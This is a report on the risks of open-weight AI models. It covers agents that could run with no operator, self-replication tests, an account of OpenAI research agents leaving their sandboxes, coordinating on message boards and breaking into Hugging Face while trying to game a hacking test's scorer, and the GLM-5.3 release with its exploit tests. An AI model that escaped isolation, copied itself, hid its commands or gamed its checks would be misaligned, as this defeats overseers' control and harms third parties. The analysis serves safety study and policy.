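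For the newest models, the size of the weights is a bigger obstacle to private use than the length of the input. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 748 billion parameters in total, which would take up 374 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory could hold them, and a million tokens of text would add less than one gigabyte.

Speed still limits home users. The model uses about 8 billion parameters, and so roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations, for each token it reads. A desktop that manages 20 trillion operations a second would need at least 13 minutes to read a million tokens. However, software can save the finished cache to disk, so an agent that always works from the same manual has to process it only once. People who want more speed can rent data-centre chips.

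### Changes that leave no altered weights

Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 produces a new file, and an investigator who obtains it can compare it with the original. An agent that has learned its job from a manual in its context window still runs on the original weights, so a register of modified models would not include it. Legal thresholds based on training compute would not cover the change either, because no training took place. When the session ends, the agent loses what it learned unless somebody has saved the notes or the cache.

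To find out what such an agent could do, an investigator would need the documents, memory files and logs from the session. A deployer running downloaded weights may hold the only copies of this material and has no technical need to keep them. Casper and colleagues propose tools for tracing where a model came from, but here they would identify only the unmodified original.

One advantage of text over weights is that people can read it. If an agent has written itself a note to skip an approval step, a manager can open the memory file and delete the line. Finding and removing the same habit in a fine-tuned model would be much harder. An organisation that wants to supervise its own agents may therefore do better to teach them through files than through training. With this approach, a hospital could also replace an outdated guideline in minutes and keep patient records out of the weights.

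Testers can account for some of this before a release by filling the context window with specialist documents and measuring what the model does with them, but they cannot include documents that nobody has written yet. If a security company publishes the details of a new software flaw in November, an agent running on weights from June can read them the same day.

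## Agents that act with no operator in charge

An agent normally stops when somebody stops paying for its computers or cuts off its access to a model. If it could obtain computers and model access for itself, it would no longer need a deployer. Researchers have tested many of the necessary abilities, mostly in laboratories. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers.

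### What an agent would need

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to do to keep running without human help. It would have to earn at least as much as it spent on model use, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. It would also have to start new copies faster than others shut down existing ones. If hosting companies remove ten copies a week and the agent starts only eight, it will eventually disappear. It would also have to adapt when websites change their rules and when its ways of earning money stop working.

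Open weights meet only some of these needs.

| Need | Agent built on a closed model | Agent built on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Depends on a service that can cut it off | Can use any copy of the weights |
| Computing power | The service runs the model | Has to rent or steal a large enough machine |
| Money | Pays for each request | Pays for the machine, unless it steals one |
| Protection from shutdown | The model's developer can stop every copy | Each machine's owner or host can stop only the copies there |

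The agent gets the trained model, its most expensive part, for free. Finding a machine to run it on is harder, especially for a model as large as GLM-5.3. A smaller model could run on many more machines but would usually be less capable.

There is little evidence that agents can support themselves financially. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a different system that reportedly cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent might therefore just break even, but nobody measured both earnings and running costs for the same agent. On a 2025 test of complete freelance jobs, leading agents succeeded only about 2.5% of the time. That result is old, and later models may do much better.

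An agent can hold cryptocurrency without proving its identity, and some cloud services accept cryptocurrency as payment. Other services verify their customers' identities. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed these checks among the steps that models could not reliably complete.

People might launch such an agent to make money or as an experiment. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their creator, who could then stop them by withdrawing the funds. An organisation could also lose track of its agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of copies that keep running after the organisation believes it has shut them down. Their actions could still be traced to the organisation, but no one could stop them all.

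### Tests of self-copying

AISI's RepliBench breaks self-copying into separate tasks, such as buying computing power and passing identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. But the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

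*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test that combined hacking and copying. The agent had to break into a server, install a model and its scaffold there, and get the new copy to answer requests. The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

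| Model | Attempts | Refused | Working copies, as a share of attempts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 33% |

Refusals stopped more than half of the attempts with Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4, but users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. When Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse, it gained full control of the server in 64% of attempts but produced a working copy in only 19%. Some agents, most often those using Opus 4.6, downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, so an agent built on a closed model can also use open weights.

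A copy could make more copies. In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had told the models to spread. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that, for these reasons, outside experts found the results less dramatic than they sounded. The experiment also did not test whether an agent could earn money or hide from people trying to remove it. Air and colleagues measured whether models could copy themselves, not whether they would choose to, but they cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure.

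A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) presented a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself. Older worms exploit flaws chosen in advance, so fixing those flaws stops them. This one used an open-weight model to plan a different attack for each machine. It ran the model on machines it had already captured, so no AI company could refuse its requests or close its account.

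Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, gives the worm's success rates as about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for making a copy. Multiplied together, these give about 37% for the whole sequence. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying, so the 88% probably overstates what the model could do alone. But the worm did not need to succeed every time, because other copies could retry a machine after the first attempt failed.

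Developers have given self-copying less weight in their safety rules even as AI systems have become better at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that does not delay a release.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal store. On 12 May one agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. More agents began leaving notes, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet.

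OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security problems did not know how significant it was. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of the store. An alert the next day led staff to the test, and they decided not to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the store, which also erased the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access.

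On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to administering several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, taken internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They had also copied some private data, including material from another hacking test. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets.

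OpenAI invited investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents read the board and declined to take part because the attack was unethical.

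The agents were trying to cheat on the hacking test. OpenAI first said that the models were after the solutions (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). METR later found that agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they mainly searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their results. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the test's tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

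METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and covered only the period up to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, though METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised commands it was running.

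### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. To reconstruct it, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days and avoided sending the stolen keys in the log outside the company. In a later timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

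When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible or whether the attacker had used a closed or an open-weight model. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert exposed suspicious activity inside OpenAI, where agents had gained control of a research system. OpenAI staff connected the two cases on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

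OpenAI stopped the hacking tests and disabled 311 parts of the store that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down, and it had locked away their weights. Six days later, it found and shut down one more version. It also paused part of the training of its newest models and reviewed records from millions of earlier runs to find out how the behaviour developed.

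### What the incident says about open and closed models

Keeping a model closed does not guarantee control over it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's Mythos had also escaped from a test environment and that METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI had the means to prevent the break-in but did not use them all. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and OpenAI says it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

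Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it, and used an open-weight model to help understand what had happened. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that restrictions on closed models may be making people less safe by getting in defenders' way. Hugging Face advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial services. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted model. Approving defenders in advance could solve part of the problem, although they might still have to send sensitive data to an outside company.

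OpenAI's control over the agents mattered most after the attack. It had their reasoning, training records and weights, so it could identify the models, shut them down and try to correct the behaviour. If the same attack had come from an open-weight model on a rented server, Hugging Face could still have repaired its systems and cancelled the stolen keys, but it could not have identified the model from its own log. Investigators would have had to trace the server and persuade its host to act, and no developer could have withdrawn the model.

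Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, fears in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that future agents could hide inside an AI company while the company keeps supplying their computing power. Cotra expects leading agents to be able to do this within about six months of August 2026. The July incident is only limited evidence for that forecast, because the agents made little effort to hide from people. If the forecast is right, an agent could escape control without published weights or its own income.

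### When nobody wants the controls

Much of the research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants control and will at least take basic precautions, such as isolating the agent, monitoring its work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anyone who downloads a model can skip these steps to save money, satisfy curiosity or cause harm, and better monitoring methods don't help if nobody installs them. Critics therefore argue that researchers pay too little attention to agents whose operators take no precautions.

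These methods can make the most powerful systems safer even if not everyone uses them. Operators who keep control of their models can also use those models to find flaws and defend against uncontrolled agents. Most businesses have their own reasons to supervise an agent that spends their money and acts in their name. The critics' argument is strongest for the minority who don't care about supervision or who want the agent to be hard to stop.

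Some researchers also expect the leading companies to discover dangerous behaviour first, leaving time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI published a detailed account about six weeks after the attack, but another company might keep a similar incident secret. There is also no agreed standard for how much evidence should stop a release. Even if most developers stopped publishing weights, one that continued could make the ability widely available.

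The time to prepare may also be short. OpenAI warned in August that open-source models would soon reach comparable abilities, and by December they were only about five months behind in hacking. Defenders can use the same open-weight models, but they need staff and computers to run them, which Hugging Face had but a small hospital or town council might lack.

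## What followed one open release: GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, giving selected partners early access, and published the weights on 28 August. By the end of October, at least five organisations had tested the model's hacking abilities, and people were arguing about whether its release had done any harm.

### The launch, the delay and the licence

At the launch, Z.ai said it needed about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for users whose identity it had verified. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer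 publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

Of these measures, only the training would remain in a downloaded copy. Axios reported that Z.ai had acknowledged on X that it could not control how people used or modified the published model. The day after publication, the German technology site KIberblick pointed out in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders could not judge what the two-week delay had achieved. Later tests found the safeguards weak, but without an outside test from before the delay, nobody can say how much Z.ai had improved them.

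The delay also gave defenders a short head start. Z.ai announced a programme called Open Source Shield to check selected open-source projects for flaws and give their maintainers access to its models. This resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had given trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. But Glasswing's members had a model of this kind almost five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, while Z.ai's partners had theirs two weeks before.

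The licence lets people use, change, share and sell the model, with one unusual condition. A company that runs the model for others and lets them control its inputs or training must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. An English-language account of the licence, *GLM-5.3*, adds that Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, and that companies that only build the model into a finished product are exempt. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, published a day earlier, has a standard open-source licence without this condition.

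The condition applies to only a few of the world's largest cloud companies, which are also among the hosts best able to monitor their customers. Small hosting companies and criminals with rented servers don't need a review. The condition may give Z.ai some influence over how the biggest hosts protect the model, but it does little to prevent misuse of private copies.

### What outside testers found

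CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic quote its conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had tested earlier open-weight models in much the same way, so it could compare GLM-5.3 with them directly.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trade press reported near-parity, as in Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Fasano and colleagues, who had bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques, concluded that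 the weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the results support its own decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, which it made because it expected such abilities to spread. But other testers also found the model strong at hacking. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed a similar improvement in its own tests.

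The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting any attack completed at least once is lenient, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but it is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying without being caught.

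*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignoring instructions in separate tests. Even a well-meaning deployer who gives the model a harmless task may therefore find it doing things it was told not to do. Anyone running a downloaded copy has to notice this behaviour without outside help.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

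The most detailed evidence of what someone could do with GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether the model could attack the Firefox web browser during its "patch gap", the time between when a security fix appears in the browser's public code and when users receive it. During this gap, an attacker can use the fix to find where the current version is vulnerable.

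The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page prepared by the model would have been enough to send a file from the user's computer to the attacker. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

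The Firefox work cost Epoch AI more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. The six successful attacks account for about 6% of that. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay for preparation, though perhaps less if somebody else had already shown the attack was possible. Epoch AI then spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might change that result.

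Besides reading published fixes, the model had to use a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the protections in the most recent Firefox versions. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

No provider's safeguards, including those on Z.ai's own service, interrupted the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. This separately suggests that the safeguards were weak in practice, and it comes from an organisation that doesn't sell a competing model.

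Ament and colleagues advise software developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them and to release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Even perfect timing by Mozilla would not help people who delay installing the update.

### The dispute over harm

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the danger had been exaggerated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats and reconsiders this argument. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview in April as too dangerous for general release. Lambert read the tests as showing that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, yet more than a month after anyone could download it, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the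 Mythos weights had leaked in April. There would have been more attacks, but Lambert thought this would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

Lambert directed the argument at people who had predicted something much worse. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wrote that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month before.

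Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the previous model, GLM-5.2, had raised similar concerns among security researchers because it made advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. GLM-5.2 was far worse at building attacks than GLM-5.3, so its record is little help in predicting what GLM-5.3 might be used for. This weakens a sceptic's objection that each new model brings the same alarm.

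A wave of critical software flaws was then disclosed in October, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service for developing software. Some people called the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

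The next day, Lambert partly revised the argument, still largely standing by it but "nervous about it", and admitted to not being an expert on cybersecurity. Lambert said "fine" had been too vague, because the software industry now faced an expensive and turbulent change in how it works, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting disaster. But Lambert thought that so far technology companies had only had to work extra hard, which is different from public infrastructure failing. In Lambert's view, the Firefox experiment shows why attacks don't automatically lead to harm, since an attacker also has to get people to visit the prepared page.

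A leak in April would have come at a worse time, which weakens the original argument. According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. If that work partly explains why little happened in September, the calm after GLM-5.3 does not show that an April leak would have been harmless. The comparison also assumes that the two models are equally dangerous. Anthropic's test supports this for building individual attacks, but it doesn't settle how the models compare in a long campaign against a defended network.

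### Why it is hard to trace an attack to a model

By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the Donweb article, which relies on Lambert. Lambert's later essay does not trace the PHP2Shell or GitLab flaws or the suspected Binance theft to the model either. Criminals may still have used it without investigators being able to tell.

Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. A victim's records may show which commands the attacker ran, but not which model wrote them. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could not even tell whether the model was closed or open. An attacker can also use different models for different parts of a job, and some victims never discover or report an attack. When investigators reach a conclusion, it may be months later.

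A simple calculation shows how little silence can reveal. Suppose someone thinks there is a chance p that criminals have used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack, and a chance d that the public would know by now if they had. If no report appears, the updated estimate is

chance of an attack, given no report = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

With p at 50% and d at only 10%, the estimate falls to 47%, so the silence barely changes it. For an attack that shut down a country's hospitals or power supply, d might be 90%, because people would notice the damage even if they could not identify the model. The estimate then falls to 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the quiet first month is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster but little evidence against an increase in ordinary theft and extortion.

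The October disclosures are also weak evidence that GLM-5.3 did harm. A disclosure often means that someone reported a flaw so it could be fixed, and defenders were using several strong models, both open and closed, to find flaws. Lambert read the strain on responders partly as a sign that the system was working. But each published fix opens a patch gap that attackers can use, so many fixes at once can temporarily increase attacks even if they make software safer in the long run.

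### Marginal risk

Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would not by itself show that releasing the weights had caused harm, since the attacker might have succeeded with another model. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools:

marginal harm = harm if the weights are published − harm if they are not

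Suppose 100 attacks a month would succeed without the release. After the release, criminals use the new model in 40 successful attacks a month, 25 of which would have succeeded anyway with other tools. Defenders use the model to prevent ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the monthly total rises from 100 to 105. Investigators could in principle trace 40 attacks to the model, although the release raised the total by only five. If the 15 new attacks did much more damage than the ten prevented ones would have done, that increase of five would understate the harm, so a proper estimate has to count harm as well as attacks.

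Nobody knows these numbers for GLM-5.3 yet, but the tests show where it probably added something. The table gives scores Z.ai reported at or after launch for finding flaws (CyberGym) and building attacks (ExploitBench).

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Mythos 5 (closed, restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

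GLM-5.3 was little better at finding flaws than models people could already download. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, puts another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 83.3% on CyberGym. The improvement in building attacks was much larger. In July, US and UK government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 such successes. The Kimi result means that attackers had less to work with before GLM-5.3, which makes the new model's contribution larger, though *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes the same result as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may be exaggerated.

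The most capable closed models were better at building attacks than GLM-5.3, and KIberblick argues that anyone who can afford the hardware for such a large model could also pay $20 for access to a commercial one. But an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware, and Epoch AI, for example, paid for access to GLM-5.3 over the internet. And $20 would not have bought the closed models' full abilities, because ordinary customers get them with safeguards on, while CAISI had the safeguards switched off for its comparison with Kimi K3. KIberblick itself says the real change is that no provider can block someone who runs the model privately.

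Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 through its own service before it published the weights, and that service did not stop Epoch AI's attacks. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, an attacker could probably still have done similar work as a paying customer. Publishing the weights also let attackers work without being watched, remove the remaining refusals and continue after a ban, which matters most to those who expect somebody to look for them.

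Compared with ordinary tools, GLM-5.3 mainly saves labour. Skilled attackers could already exploit a patch gap, but Ament and colleagues say that this took considerable time and expertise, so few did. Now that it costs $1,000 and takes less than two days, many more people could try. But some attackers were already using open-weight models or similar software. In the week of GLM-5.3's launch, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so it counts as part of the risk that existed without the model.

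The same test applies to the benefits. Z.ai said at the launch that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or serious, including some in the Linux operating system's core. These discoveries show how useful the models can be, but they came before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, so they aren't benefits of publishing them. The repaired Firefox flaw is a better example, although Epoch AI might have found it through Z.ai's service anyway. The clearest benefit goes to defenders who cannot use a closed model because it refuses to examine attack code or because they must keep their data private. Finding a flaw prevents harm only after someone repairs it and users install the repair.

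This evidence suggests that the release made it easier to build attacks, especially for people without access to a restricted model, and gave some defenders an equally useful tool. It is unknown whether attacks or repairs increased more, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance. The added risk is also temporary in one sense, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 68 days after GLM-5.3's. Once attackers could download that stronger model, withdrawing GLM-5.3 would have achieved much less.

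Anyone who judges releases one at a time may find each one acceptable because it adds little to the model before it, even if the whole series greatly increases what attackers can do. How much a release appears to add also depends on which model it is compared with and when. GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, but 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published ten weeks earlier.

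## Testing, delaying or blocking a release

Until 28 August 2026, Z.ai could still have kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private, sold access only through its own service, or extended its two-week delay indefinitely. Once people had downloaded the weights, anyone who wanted to stop the model's use would have had to find and persuade every person with a copy.

A developer can't take back weights it has published, so if further tests might reveal something important, a delay can be worthwhile even when the release is probably safe. A delay achieves little if nobody uses the time to test the model or repair vulnerable software, and it keeps the model from people who would have been using it. The developer also has to keep the weights secure while it decides, or a leak like LLaMA's could spread them first.

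### What a sound test includes

An attacker may modify a model before using it, so testers need to prepare it as an attacker would. They should remove its refusals, fine-tune it for the harmful task, and connect it to a good scaffold with the tools and specialist documents the task requires. They should also combine these steps, since every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when fine-tuning was combined with supplying documents.

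Testers also need to make enough attempts. Suppose a model fails at an attack ten times out of ten. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. After n failures and no successes, the highest rate that remains plausible by this standard is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3 ÷ n for large n. A model that fails 100 times in 100 attempts could therefore still have a success rate of 3%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts may be enough to compare two models, but they are too few to show that a model can't do something.

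The same tests should cover the best models that people can already download, since the decision depends on what the new release would add. Whoever makes the decision should also set the threshold before seeing the results. The UK AI Security Institute uses a format called a safety case, which Özcan and colleagues consider particularly useful for open releases. The developer makes a precise claim and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it. For example, the developer might claim that $1 million of fine-tuning could not make the model better at hacking than the best model already available.

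Choosing the threshold takes expertise in the danger itself. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both organisations found that people still needed substantial biological expertise to create such a weapon with AI. But the National Academies studied specialised design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. A regulator relying on only one of these reports might test the wrong kind of model or set the wrong threshold.

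Companies have applied very different standards to releases. Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. In May 2025, Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for biological and similar weapons. That same month, DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which later outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but nobody was required to check whether it was before DeepSeek published it.

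### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing the weights at once or never publishing them. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before publishing the largest. A developer today could give a model to a few defenders, then sell access through a monitored service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The developer would get evidence from real use while it could still withdraw the model.

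In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on the evidence that it is safe. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers. Models already released could stay available if they met a credible standard for low risk.

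Verified downloads are safer when fewer groups are approved. Suppose each approved group has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 20 groups and 92% with 500. A sandbox largely avoids this risk because researchers never hold the weights, but the operator has to pay for the computers, vet the users and decide which experiments to allow. A sandbox also wouldn't help a clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own machines.

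The proposal doesn't set the thresholds, which is the most contentious decision. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop them jointly, because people can use a released model in any country. As of July 2025, they found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

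The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a language model, a common estimate of the first stage of training is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A very large modern model can fall below the threshold if it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has more parameters in total but uses only about 8 billion for each token. Unless later training added a great deal of computation, it would reach the threshold only after about 208 trillion tokens, more than 13 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

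The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding it, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities and number of users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a powerful model before its release, but the provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it.

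Providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation and the information for other businesses, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. Models that pose systemic risk don't qualify. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, nor do models with certain licence restrictions, such as limits based on the scale of use. GLM-5.3's security review for the largest companies might therefore disqualify it, while GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a standard licence, could qualify if it posed no systemic risk.

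A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and so encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the model. The Act has separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model.

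Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to fix a problem, restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web reported that month that fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

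### What a recall can achieve

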